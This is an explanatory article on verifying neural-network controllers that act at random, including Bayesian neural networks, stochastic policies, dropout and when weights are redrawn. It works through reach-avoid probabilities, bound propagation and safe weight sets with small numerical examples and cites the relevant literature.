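# Verifying controllers that act at random: stochastic policies and Bayesian neural networks

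## Controllers that act at random and what can be guaranteed about them

A neural controller is a neural network that takes in a system's current state, or measurements of it, and outputs the next command to a component such as a motor, brake or steering column. Engineers often train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator and an algorithm adjusts its weights to favour the actions that earn reward. Verifying the trained controller means trying to prove that it brings the system to its goal and keeps it out of dangerous states, or at least estimating how likely it is to do so, with a known margin of error.

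Many controllers always give the same command in the same state. Others are random by design, so the same state can produce a harmless command one moment and a harmful one the next. Bayesian neural networks are one such family, and their formal safety had received much less attention than that of ordinary networks when *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) addressed it. The guarantees a verifier can give about a random controller depend on where the randomness enters and on whether they must cover every possible run or may leave out a few.

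### The closed loop

A standard practice task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a widely used simulation of this task, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. A run fails once the pole leans more than 12° from vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. If neither happens, the run stops after 500 steps.

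Write x_k for the state at step k and u_k for the action. The next state is then

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + v_k

where f stands for the physics and v_k for environmental noise, meaning randomness in the system itself, such as gusts of wind or an uneven track. The cart-pole simulation has no such noise after the start, so v_k is zero there. The controller reads x_k and applies u_k, the system moves to x_{k+1}, and the controller reads that. This circle is the closed loop.

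The feedback loop between controller and environment makes verification hard. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise verification, which checks whether the network can choose a bad action in a given region of states, from multi-step verification, which checks whether the whole loop can ever reach a bad state. A controller may pass step-wise verification at every step and still fail multi-step verification, because small errors compound. Tools for step-wise verification are now mature. For multi-step verification, the survey identifies scalability as the main bottleneck.

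### Where the chance comes from

A controller chooses its action in each state according to a policy, π. A deterministic policy returns one action per state, while a stochastic policy returns a probability distribution over actions, from which the controller samples. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) lists several reasons for using stochastic policies, including hidden information and conflicting objectives.

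Two forms of stochastic policy are the most common, according to OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening part of a tutorial on reinforcement learning. The categorical form suits a short list of actions. The network's last layer produces one score z_j per action, a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_j = e^{z_j} / (e^{z_1} + … + e^{z_m})

With a score of 2 for "left" and 0 for "right", the cart-pole controller pushes left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. About one push in eight therefore goes right, even when the pole is close to falling. For continuous actions such as a torque, the usual choice is a Gaussian policy, in which the network outputs a mean μ(x) and the controller adds scaled noise: u = μ(x) + σ(x)·z, where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Some implementations compute the spread σ from the state, while others learn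 a single spread for all states. Softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, and Gaussian noise is unbounded, so both policies leave some chance of almost any action.

Dropout is a second source of randomness. During training, it switches off a random subset of the network's hidden units at each pass, which makes the network less prone to overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, each pass uses a new random pattern of switched-off units, called the dropout mask, so the same state gives varying outputs. People leave it on mainly because *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout training amounts to a form of approximate Bayesian inference, so the spread of the outputs can serve as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

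The third source of randomness is the weights. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights w instead of fixed values. Training uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior p(w) with the data D, which gives the weight posterior p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)·p(w). To act, the controller samples one complete set of weights, which makes an ordinary deterministic network, and applies that network's output. It may sample new weights at every step or only once per run, and this choice changes the probability of failure.

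Nobody can write down the exact posterior for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and tunes the means and spreads until the divergence from the true posterior is as small as the family allows. This doubles the number of quantities to learn. Variational inference also tends to settle around a single solution and so understate the uncertainty, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, find in Monte Carlo dropout as well. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo assumes no shape for the posterior. It simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records its positions, which converge on true posterior samples if the simulation runs long enough. This takes a great deal of computation.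 Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and they spread the work over 512 specialised processors. They also found that methods requiring less computation produce noticeably different predictions.

A poor approximation of the posterior matters less for verification when the BNN is the controller than when it models the physics. A controller that draws its weights from a crude Gaussian behaves according to that Gaussian, so a theorem about the Gaussian is a theorem about the controller. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti et al., 2023) studies the second case, where the dynamics f are a BNN learned from data and the controller is deterministic. Its guarantees hold for the particular posterior that was computed,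 as the paper notes, and the real system need not follow that posterior.

A controller that uses a Bayesian neural network (BNN) does not necessarily act at random. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) trained BNNs to steer a simulated car from camera images. The car always takes the most likely steering angle under the BNN, so the policy is deterministic. They used the spread of the weights only to flag doubtful decisions.

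### The reach-avoid probability

Most of the questions that verifiers ask about these loops have a common form. Fix a goal set G of states, a safe set S that does not overlap with it, and a time horizon of N steps. The reach-avoid probability is the chance that the system enters G within N steps without first leaving S:

P_reach(x_0) = Pr[ x_k ∈ G for some k ≤ N, and x_j ∈ S for every j < k ]

For the cart-pole, G might contain the states where the pole is within 1° of upright and the cart is within 0.1 units of the centre, and S might contain all other states inside the failure limits.

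Simulating every possible future forwards is hopeless, but one can calculate backwards from the deadline. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success for a system that is in state x at step k. At the deadline only the goal counts, so V_N(x) = 1 on G and 0 elsewhere. For earlier steps:

- V_k(x) = 1 if x is in G, because the system has already arrived;
- V_k(x) = the expected value of V_{k+1} at the next state, if x is in S;
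- V_k(x) = 0 everywhere else, because the system has already failed.

The expectation averages over both sources of randomness in the step, the controller's draw and the environmental noise. Wicker and colleagues prove by induction that V_0(x_0) equals the reach-avoid probability.

A system moves along a line of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. Cell 0 is a pit, cell 3 is the goal, and in cells 1 and 2 the policy steps right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. With one step left, the system reaches the goal with probability 0.8 from cell 2 and cannot reach it from cell 1. To calculate the probabilities with n steps left, the only earlier results needed are those with n − 1 steps left.

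| Steps left | Success from cell 1 | Success from cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.928 |
| 4 | 0.8 × 0.928 = 0.742 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.928 |

With unlimited time the two values settle at about 0.762 and 0.952. The remaining probability belongs to runs that fall into the pit.

Bacci and Parker use the complementary recursion to compute the probability of failure within k steps. Failure states get the value 1, and every other state gets the average over its successors. Existing software can do such calculations for systems with finitely many states. For example, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) combine a trained stochastic policy with a model of its environment and pass the result to Storm, a probabilistic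 model checker.

The recursion assumes that the future depends on the past only through the current state. This holds for a controller that draws its randomness afresh at every step, but not for one that keeps a single draw throughout the run. The recursion also needs the expectation at every state. A cart has infinitely many positions, and for a BNN the expectation is an integral over all the weights that has no closed form. Wicker and colleagues therefore divide the state space into cells and store for each cell a lower bound on V_k that holds everywhere in the cell. To find this bound, they need to know what a network can output over a whole region of inputs.

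### Bound propagation

The usual tool for that is bound propagation. It pushes a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time and keeps, at each layer, a range that certainly contains every value the layer can take. Consider a network with one input x between −0.5 and 0.5, two hidden neurons and one output:

h_1 = max(x + 0.5, 0)

h_2 = max(x, 0)

u = h_1 − 2·h_2

Over the given inputs, h_1 lies between 0 and 1 and h_2 between 0 and 0.5. The smallest u these ranges allow is 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1, and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1. So u lies in [−1, 1].

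The interval [−1, 1] is correct but much too wide. As x increases, u rises from 0 at x = −0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0, then falls back to 0 at x = 0.5, so its real range is [0, 0.5]. The calculation treats h_1 and h_2 as independent, although both depend on x. For u to equal −1, h_1 would have to be 0, which happens only at x = −0.5, while h_2 was 0.5, which happens only at x = 0.5. If any command below −0.2 were dangerous, the network would still be safe, but the calculated interval would be too wide to prove this.

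Two common remedies work best together. The first is to split the input range. For x between −0.5 and 0, h_2 is always 0 and the intervals give exactly [0, 0.5], but for x between 0 and 0.5 they still give only [−0.5, 1]. The second is to carry linear expressions in x through the layers instead of intervals. For x between 0 and 0.5, both neurons are active, so u = (x + 0.5) − 2x = 0.5 − x. The range is again [0, 0.5], which completes the proof. In a large network, many neurons switch on and off within any region, so the linear expressions become inexact bounds and the verifier has to keep splitting. Marzari and colleagues note that the number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case.

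The same arithmetic works when weights are uncertain. If the weight of 2 on h_2 can instead lie anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2, the first, unsplit calculation gives u in [−1.1, 1]. This interval contains the values of u for every network with a weight in that range.

Bound propagation errs only by overestimating the range of a network's outputs. If the computed range contains no dangerous outputs, the network cannot produce any. If the range does contain some, the network may be dangerous or the bounds may be loose, and the calculation alone does not show which.

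### What kind of promise

Sure safety, the strictest guarantee, means that no run allowed by the stated assumptions ever reaches an unsafe state, however unlikely the run. It can cover unlimited time. Lechner and colleagues argue for this standard with the example of a fleet of a million cars. If each car has a 0.1% chance of failing, which a 99.9% guarantee permits, about a thousand will fail.

Random controllers often cannot meet that standard, since a rare draw may produce a terrible action. A weaker guarantee is a sound bound on a probability, which is a computed number that is provably no higher than the true probability of success, or no lower than the true probability of failure. Bacci and Parker prove that the chance of failure within k steps never exceeds the value they calculate on a coarser, finite model of the loop. A sound bound may still be far from the true probability. For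 one of their policies, which keeps a ball bouncing, rectangular regions of states gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the failure probability over 20 steps, while octagonal regions gave a bound of 0. The policy was therefore safe over those steps, and the bound of 0.63 was due to the coarseness of the rectangles. Refuting a bound above zero takes more than one observed failure; it requires evidence that the true probability lies beyond the bound, such as an exact calculation or far more failures in independent runs than the bound could plausibly produce.

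A statistical estimate comes from running the loop many times and counting. Michelmore and colleagues use a classical inequality, the Chernoff bound, to settle in advance how many runs they need. If the number of independent runs n satisfies

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

then the observed fraction of safe runs differs from the true probability by more than θ with a chance of at most γ. To come within one percentage point with 95% confidence (θ = 0.01, γ = 0.05) takes 18,445 runs. To come within a tenth of a point takes about 1.84 million. The size of the network does not appear in the formula, and neither does the number of state variables, which is why the method scales to a camera-driven car where proofs struggle. On the other hand, every simulated run has to stop at some point, so the estimate covers a finite horizon only, and it carries the admitted risk γ of being wrong by more than θ. A larger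 independent sample whose own margin of error excludes the estimate would refute it.

Papers do not always distinguish between the last two. Marzari and colleagues, for instance, group methods that sample runs with methods that propagate bounds on probabilities under the heading "probabilistic". But "the failure probability is at most 2%" and "we are 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 2%" are different claims. The second involves chance from both the controller and the sampler. Both claims, like sure safety, assume that f describes the real system, which computation on f cannot check.

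### A loop small enough to solve by hand

A system with one state variable and one weight already shows most of the difficulties. Call it the toy loop:

x_{k+1} = 1.5·x_k + u_k, with u_k = −w·x_k

There is no environmental noise, and with u_k = 0 the state grows by half at every step. The controller is about the smallest possible BNN, with a single weight w that follows a normal distribution with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.4. It counteracts the state with an input proportional to it, and w is the gain. A run is unsafe once |x| ≥ 1. Lechner and colleagues test their method on a similar but larger problem, in which a BNN has to hold an unstable linear system with two state variables near the origin.

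Inserting the action into the first equation gives x_{k+1} = (1.5 − w)·x_k. If w stays fixed, every step multiplies the state by the same factor, and after k steps

|x_k| = |1.5 − w|^k · |x_0|

Everything hangs on |1.5 − w|. Below 1 the state shrinks towards zero, and a run that starts safe stays safe for ever. Above 1 it grows, and every run that does not start exactly at zero becomes unsafe sooner or later. The dividing values are w = 0.5 and w = 2.5, where the state keeps its size. From x_0 = 0.5 the runs look like this:

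| Fixed w | Factor 1.5 − w | First states after x_0 = 0.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.6, 0.72, 0.864, 1.037 | unsafe at step 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | stays at 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.125, 0.063, 0.031 | shrinks |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | reaches zero in one step |
| 2.0 | −0.5 | −0.25, 0.125, −0.063, 0.031 | alternates and shrinks |
| 2.7 | −1.2 | −0.6, 0.72, −0.864, 1.037 | alternates, unsafe at step 4 |

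A controller can thus fail by pushing too weakly or too hard. Pushing too weakly is far more likely, because w = 0.5 lies only 1.25 standard deviations below the mean, while w = 2.5 lies 3.75 above it.

The toy loop also shows how bound propagation can go wrong in a feedback loop. With w fixed at its mean of 1.0 and x_0 anywhere in [−0.5, 0.5], the true states halve at every step. A verifier that bounds the controller and the physics separately gets [−0.5, 0.5] for u and [−0.75, 0.75] for 1.5·x, which add up to [−1.25, 1.25]. After one step it can no longer rule out an unsafe state, and each further step multiplies the interval by 2.5. The interval grows because separate bounds don't account for u always opposing x. Bounding (1.5 − w)·x as one expression removes the error entirely in this example. With a real network in the loop, linear bounds that express u in terms of x remove only part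 of the error, and the rest accumulates with every step of the horizon.

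## Randomness drawn once per run or afresh at every step

The same BNN, with the same weight posterior, can produce controllers with very different failure rates depending on when its weights are sampled. Code that samples the weights before the control loop uses one network for the whole run, while code that samples them inside the loop uses a new network at every step. The claim "the controller is safe with probability 0.95" has no definite meaning unless we know which of these the controller does.

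A controller's redraw schedule is the rule for when it draws new random values. Softmax and Gaussian policies normally sample at every step, so the choice of schedule seldom comes up for them. For BNNs and controllers that keep dropout on, drawing once per run and drawing at every step are both natural choices.

### Where the average goes

Write π_w for the ordinary network with weights w. If the controller draws once per run, its probability of staying safe from x_0 is

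P_run(x_0) = ∫ P(x_0; w) · p(w | D) dw

where P(x_0; w) is the probability that the loop stays safe with w held fixed. Without environmental noise, a run with fixed weights either stays safe or does not, so P(x_0; w) is 1 or 0, and P_run is simply the share of the posterior that works.

If the controller redraws at every step, the averaging happens inside each transition:

T(X | x) = ∫ Pr[ f(x, π_w(x)) + v ∈ X ] · p(w | D) dw

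This is the probability that the next state lies in the set X, given the current state x. The backward recursion for V_k then uses T at every step, and w no longer appears in it.

In a system without noise, let s(w_0, w_1, …, w_{N−1}) equal 1 if a run that uses w_0 in the first step, w_1 in the second and so on stays safe for N steps, and 0 otherwise. If the controller draws once per run, the probability of staying safe is the average of s(w, w, …, w) over a single draw w. If it redraws at every step, the probability is the average of s(w_0, w_1, …, w_{N−1}) over N independent draws. The two averages are equal for N = 1 but can differ from N = 2 onwards, so no test of single actions can tell the two controllers apart.

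### The toy loop under both schedules

Start the toy loop at x_0 = 0.2. With one draw per run, it stays safe for all time exactly when w lies between 0.5 and 2.5. As w has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.4, the probability of this is

P(|1.5 − w| ≤ 1) = P(0.5 ≤ w ≤ 2.5) ≈ 0.894

Only about 4.6% of runs fail within the first ten steps, while 10.6% fail eventually, so a ten-step simulation would miss more than half of the failures.

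With a new draw at every step, the factor has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.4, so its mean square is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. Because each draw is independent of the current state, E[x²] is multiplied by 0.41 at every step. This makes x² a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.

By the maximal inequality for non-negative supermartingales, the chance that such a process ever reaches a level c is at most its starting value divided by c. For example, a gambler who starts with 4 cents, never borrows, and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 4% chance of ever holding a dollar. If the chance were higher, the plan "stop at a dollar" would be worth more than 4 cents on average, which is impossible in such games. Here x² starts at 0.04 and the run becomes unsafe when x² reaches 1, so the probability of ever failing is at most 0.04 and the probability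 of safety for all time is at least 0.96.

The mean square of the state, as a multiple of its starting value, shows how quickly the schedules part:

| Step | One draw per run | New draw at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.069 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 0.012 |

When the weights are drawn once per run, the mean square falls at first and then grows without limit, because a minority of bad weights eventually dominates the average.

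The bound of 0.96 is very loose. The eighth power of the factor has a mean of 0.909 (the entry for step 4 under one draw per run), which is below 1, so x⁸ is also a supermartingale when the controller redraws at every step. It starts at 0.2⁸ = 0.00000256, so fewer than three runs in a million fail, compared with more than one in ten when the controller keeps its first draw.

A weight of 0.3 shows why the gap arises. It multiplies the state by 1.2 at each step, so the state takes nine consecutive steps to grow from 0.2 past 1. If the weight is drawn once per run, it stays at 0.3 for all nine steps and the state passes 1. If it is redrawn at every step, the next weight is usually better, so the state usually shrinks again before it passes 1.

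### A case that comes out the other way

Now imagine a car on a narrow bridge. Of all the weight draws, 1% make it swerve over the edge at once, whatever its position, and the other 99% keep it in its lane. Over 100 steps, a controller with one draw per run fails with probability 1%. A controller that redraws survives only if all 100 draws are good, so it fails with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

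At ten decisions a second, 100 steps take ten seconds of driving. After 500 steps, the probability is above 99% for the controller that draws afresh at every step, and still 1% for the controller that kept its first draw.

The probability of failure under one schedule therefore doesn't bound the probability under the other. Redrawing at every step helps when harm takes a sustained series of bad actions, but hurts when a single bad action is enough. Real systems can fail in both ways. A car, for example, can drift out of its lane slowly or leave it in one jerk. A proof for one schedule applies to the other only if it doesn't depend on the schedule. Proofs based on safe weight sets, as Lechner and colleagues define them, apply to both because they cover every run in which each draw comes from the set.

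### Why one draw per run breaks the recursion

The backward recursion assumes a Markov process, in which the probabilities of future states depend only on the current state. Drawing w once per run violates this assumption, because earlier states carry information about w.

When the toy loop is at 0.24, its next state depends on where it came from. If it came from 0.2, the factor is 1.2 and the next state will be 0.288. If it came from 0.48, the factor is 0.5 and the next state will be 0.12.

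The remedy is to make the weights part of the state. The pair (x, w) moves according to

(x_{k+1}, w_{k+1}) = ( f(x_k, π_{w_k}(x_k)) + v_k , w_k )

and this is a Markov process again, with a second component that never changes. The recursion then runs separately for each w, and a single average over the posterior at the very end gives P_run.

Running the recursion on x and the weights together is correct in principle, but it takes far more computation. A verifier that divides the state space into cells would have to divide the weight space as well, and even a small network has thousands of weights. Running the recursion on x alone avoids this, but the bound it gives can be too high. In the toy loop, the verifier would certify at least 0.96 for a controller whose true figure is 0.894.

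Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, track the state and parameters together for networks that predict a system's next state and then take their own output as input. State and parameters may start out independent, but a covariance develops between them as the network runs, and the paper's equations update it at each step. In the toy loop, x_1 = 0.2·(1.5 − w) after a single step, so state and weight are already perfectly correlated. Adams and Venturi derive their formulas by replacing the network with a linear approximation around the current point. They tested the method on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, and on a much higher-dimensional equation. The approximation makes large networks tractable, but it gives estimates of means and covariances, not sound bounds on the probability of failure.

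### Which schedule published guarantees assume

Wicker and colleagues state in a remark that their model samples new weights at each time step rather than keeping them fixed during a trajectory. Their recursion requires this. Since their BNN models the physics, they are in effect assuming that the laws of motion change at random at each time step. A lower bound on the reach-avoid probability under that assumption may not be a lower bound for a system with one fixed but unknown law.

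They call the practice common in the literature and cite *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016), which is less clear-cut than the citation suggests. The paper's algorithm trains a controller on simulated runs of a BNN model, drawing one set of weights at the start of each run and keeping it to the end. However, the paper's formula for the expected cost has two lines joined by an equals sign. The first line averages over the weights inside every time step, as if they were redrawn at each step. The second averages over them once, outside the product of steps, which is the quantity the algorithm estimates.

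The two lines are not equal in general. If the cost in the toy loop were x², its expected value at step 2 would be 0.17 times the starting value by the first line and 0.38 times by the second. A follow-up, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017), is unambiguous. It draws the weights M times and, for each draw, performs N runs with those weights fixed and only the noise resampled.

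The opposite convention to that of Wicker and colleagues appears in Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*. Their subject is physical systems whose stored energy, as a function of the state, a learner has estimated from data. A parameter θ stands for the unknown energy function. They call a set of states (1 − η)-Bayesian forward invariant if, from every starting point in the set,

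Pr[ θ : x^θ(t) stays in the set for all t ≥ 0 | D ] ≥ 1 − η

where x^θ(t) is the trajectory under the single value θ. The posterior assigns probability to whole laws of motion, and each law then applies for ever.

The proof relies on θ being fixed. It starts from a credible set, a collection of parameter values with posterior probability at least 1 − η, and requires the controller to satisfy a safety condition for every θ in the set. The trajectory for each of these values then never leaves the safe region, so the system stays safe for unlimited time with probability at least 1 − η. The main theorem adds two allowances like η, so allowing 5% for uncertainty about the stored energy and 5% for uncertainty about the motion gives a guarantee of 90%.

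This reasoning would give only a very weak guarantee if θ were redrawn at every step. In a system with discrete steps, the chance that 100 independent draws all landed in a set of probability 0.95 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The system might well be safer than that, because one draw outside the set need not cause a failure, but this reasoning could not prove it.

The guarantees of both groups concern uncertain physics, where the schedule expresses a belief about the world. Holding θ fixed is the more natural belief there, since a robot's unknown mass does not change from one step to the next. For a random controller, the schedule is a fact about the software that anyone can check by reading the code.

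### How model-based learning chose between them

Researchers who train controllers on learned physics faced this choice before verifiers did. PILCO, an influential early algorithm, models the physics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a distribution over functions, and passes a bell-shaped distribution of states from each step to the next. Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (2016), object that PILCO ignores how errors in the model persist from one step to the next, and so understates the uncertainty about later states. They replace the Gaussian process with a dropout network and simulate many particles, each a possible course of events that keeps one dropout mask for the whole run. On the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the new method settled at a lower cost than PILCO, 0.3 compared with 0.4.

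Another part of their algorithm undoes much of this. After each step it fits a single Gaussian to all the particles' states and draws every particle's next state from that Gaussian, so a particle keeps its mask but loses the state that the mask produced. In the toy loop, with many particles, each w would be paired with an unrelated state, and the mean square would shrink by 0.41 at every step, as it would if the weights were redrawn each time.

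Gal and colleagues also tried the algorithm without the refitting, so that randomness was drawn only once per run. The simulated runs then matched the real system, including a split in which half the pendulums swung clockwise and half anticlockwise. But the training procedure could not find a good controller from these split predictions. The controller it found kept the pole up for half a second, lost it and had to swing it up again. The once-per-run scheme was therefore more faithful but worse for training, and its poor training results don't justify using the refitted scheme in a safety proof.

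Refitting does not always narrow the predictions as it would in the toy loop. *HopCast* (2025) found that pooling all the models' predictions into one Gaussian at each step made the intervals too wide, and that sampling individual trajectories was better calibrated on average.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) named the two pure schedules TS1 and TS∞ in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. They train an ensemble of five networks on resampled data and send 20 particles through it. TS1 draws one of the five networks at random for each particle at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network throughout.

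Chua and colleagues give reasons for both. TS∞ fits the assumption that the true physics does not change over time. It also separates two kinds of uncertainty, because particles that share a network differ only through noise, while differences between the networks' averages reflect a lack of data. TS1 keeps the predicted trajectories from splitting into separate bundles merely because different networks' errors have compounded. *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023) also uses the per-step version, mixing particles between networks at each prediction step.

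In the experiments of Chua and colleagues, the method of carrying uncertainty forward made only a minor difference to performance, and the choice of model mattered much more. The schedule may still matter for safety. Their controller replans at every step and carries out only the first action of each plan, so it can correct a poor long-range forecast before acting on it. They also measured average reward, which can barely change even when the failure probability changes a great deal.

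### Redrawing every so often

A controller may also keep its weights for a block of m steps and then draw new ones, say once a second. To make this a Markov process, the state has to include x, the current weights and the number of steps left in the block.

Such a schedule can give a higher failure probability than either extreme. If the toy loop again starts from 0.2 but redraws its weight only every 1,000 steps, about 10.5% of runs fail in the first block, almost as many as ever fail with one draw per run. In the surviving runs the state has usually shrunk to almost zero, but each later block brings a new weight, and 1,000 steps are enough for a bad one to undo the shrinking and cause a failure. After two blocks about 11.4% of runs have failed, which is already more than ever fail under either extreme.

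The supermartingale argument deteriorates in the same way, but at much shorter block lengths. Over a block of m steps, E[x²] is multiplied by the factor given in row m of the table for one draw per run. Blocks of up to four steps still shrink the mean square, so the bound of 0.96 still holds. With blocks of five steps, the mean square nearly doubles over each block and this proof fails, although the loop may still be quite safe.

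The same choice arises across many runs. If each car in a fleet samples its weights once, at the factory, then with a controller like the one in the toy loop, 10.6% of the cars are permanently defective and the rest are sound. If every car samples new weights for each trip, the failure rate per trip is the same, but nearly every car fails at least once in 100 trips.

### Averaging several networks

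Many BNN controllers do not act on a single draw. They sample M sets of weights, run all M networks on the current state and apply the average action:

u = (1/M) · (π_{w_1}(x) + … + π_{w_M}(x))

This makes the action less variable, but the action remains random as long as M is finite and the samples are new. Depeweg and colleagues (2016) make a corresponding point about predictions, that with finitely many samples and no added noise, the predicted distribution is a set of isolated spikes.

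In the toy loop, averaging M gains gives a normal distribution with the same mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4/√M. If all M gains are drawn once per run, the probability of ever failing falls from 10.6% for M = 1 to 0.6% for M = 4 and about 3 in 10 million for M = 16. It never reaches zero, because a Gaussian is unbounded. A controller described as applying the mean action of its posterior would be deterministic if it used the exact mean, but if it estimates that mean from new samples, it is random and has a redraw schedule.

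Averaging is not always an improvement. On the narrow bridge, a group of ten draws contains at least one bad network 9.6% of the time. The car then swerves about a tenth as far as it would in a fatal swerve, but it does so far more often than a car acting on single draws makes the full swerve. Whether that is safer depends on the width of the bridge. If half the posterior steers left around an obstacle and half steers right, the average goes straight into it, and taking more samples makes the crash more likely. A guarantee for the controller that acts on single draws does not cover the one that averages, because they are different policies.

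The randomness disappears if the engineer draws the M sets of weights once, before verification, and ships exactly those. The M networks and the averaging step then form one ordinary network, roughly M times the size of each original. The verifier can analyse it with the methods for deterministic controllers.

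## Safe weight sets that keep every run safe

A Gaussian weight can take any value. If the toy loop starts at 0.2 and redraws its weight at every step, fewer than three runs in a million fail. But a draw of 6.5 or more, or of −3.5 or less, would move the state from 0.2 past the limit in one step. Such draws lie more than 11 standard deviations from the mean, so nobody will ever see one, but the loop isn't surely safe because they are possible.

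For this reason, Lechner and colleagues call BNN controllers unsafe by default. Limiting the size of the commands doesn't necessarily help. One of their test systems clips every command to between −1 and 1, but two maximum commands in the wrong direction still take it from a corner of its starting region to an unsafe state.

They address this by proving safety for part of the posterior and stopping the controller from drawing weights from the rest. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) had already defined safe weight sets for a single pass through a network, where every network drawn from the set must map all the inputs considered to acceptable outputs. The requirement is harder to meet in a closed loop, because the set must keep whole runs safe for unlimited time.

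### A box around the means

Lechner and colleagues look for a safe weight set in the shape of a box:

W_ε = [μ_1 − ε, μ_1 + ε] × … × [μ_p − ε, μ_p + ε]

Here p is the number of random weights, including biases, and μ_i is the mean of the i-th. Once a verifier has proved the box safe, the engineer changes the controller to discard any draw outside the box and draw again (rejection sampling). The controller is the deterministic network with mean weights when ε = 0 and the original BNN when ε = ∞. The aim is to find the largest ε for which a proof succeeds.

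Such a proof holds no matter when the controller redraws its weights. It is stricter than necessary for a controller that draws once per run, because it also requires safety when the weights change mid-run, which never happens with that controller.

### Turning the box into constraints

For a single pass through the network, the verifier checks whether any input in a given region, combined with any weights in the box, can produce a forbidden output. It writes this as a system of constraints and hands it to a solver. The obvious formulation multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron values, and products of unknowns take a lot of computation to solve.

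The networks in question use the ReLU activation, max(z, 0), which is never negative, and this removes the products. If a neuron outputs h ≥ 0 and the next weight lies between m − ε and m + ε, the weighted value lies between (m − ε)·h and (m + ε)·h. Both limits are linear in h, because m and ε are known numbers. The total input z_j to a neuron in the next layer therefore satisfies

Σ_i (m_ij − ε)·h_i + (b_j − ε) ≤ z_j ≤ Σ_i (m_ij + ε)·h_i + (b_j + ε)

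where m_ij is the mean of the weight from neuron i to neuron j and b_j is the mean of the bias.

This fails at the input layer, because inputs such as position or velocity can be negative. Suppose a weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the input is −2. The weighted value then lies between −3 and −1, but the formula would require it to be at least −1 and at most −3, which is impossible. The solver would therefore find no forbidden output, and the verifier would declare a possibly dangerous network safe.

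Lechner and colleagues split each input x into a positive part x⁺ = max(x, 0) and a negative part x⁻ = min(x, 0), and swap the weight limits for the negative part:

(m − ε)·x⁺ + (m + ε)·x⁻ ≤ weighted value ≤ (m + ε)·x⁺ + (m − ε)·x⁻

For x = −2 this gives −3 and −1, as it should.

The encoding is provably exact, meaning that every network in the box is safe if and only if the constraints have no solution. Bound propagation can report violations that no network in the box produces. As the weights into one neuron move continuously from the values that make its input smallest to those that make it largest, the input passes through every value in between. Each input value the constraints allow therefore comes from some choice of weights in the box. No two neurons share an incoming weight, so these choices never conflict.

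The only nonlinear parts left are the kinks in the ReLUs. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) handles each kink with a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. Each neuron doubles the maximum number of activity patterns, so a network with 16 hidden neurons has up to 65,536, although a good solver rules out most of them without trying them. MILP needs linear constraints, bounded inputs and a finite ε. Solvers without these restrictions scale worse.

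### An invariant for every draw

To get from a single pass to unlimited time, the verifier looks for an invariant, a set Inv of states that meets three conditions:

- it contains every starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- for every state x in Inv and every weight vector w in the box, the next state f(x, π_w(x)) is also in Inv.

A run starts inside Inv, and no permitted draw can move it outside, so it never becomes unsafe. The third condition covers only one step, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the loop over a long horizon, where errors could accumulate.

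In this example, the toy loop starts in a state between −0.5 and 0.5, and ε = 0.5, which is 1.25 standard deviations. The permitted weights run from 0.5 to 1.5, so the factor 1.5 − w lies between 0 and 1 and the state never grows in magnitude. The open interval from −1 to 1 meets all three conditions, so every run of the truncated controller is safe for ever.

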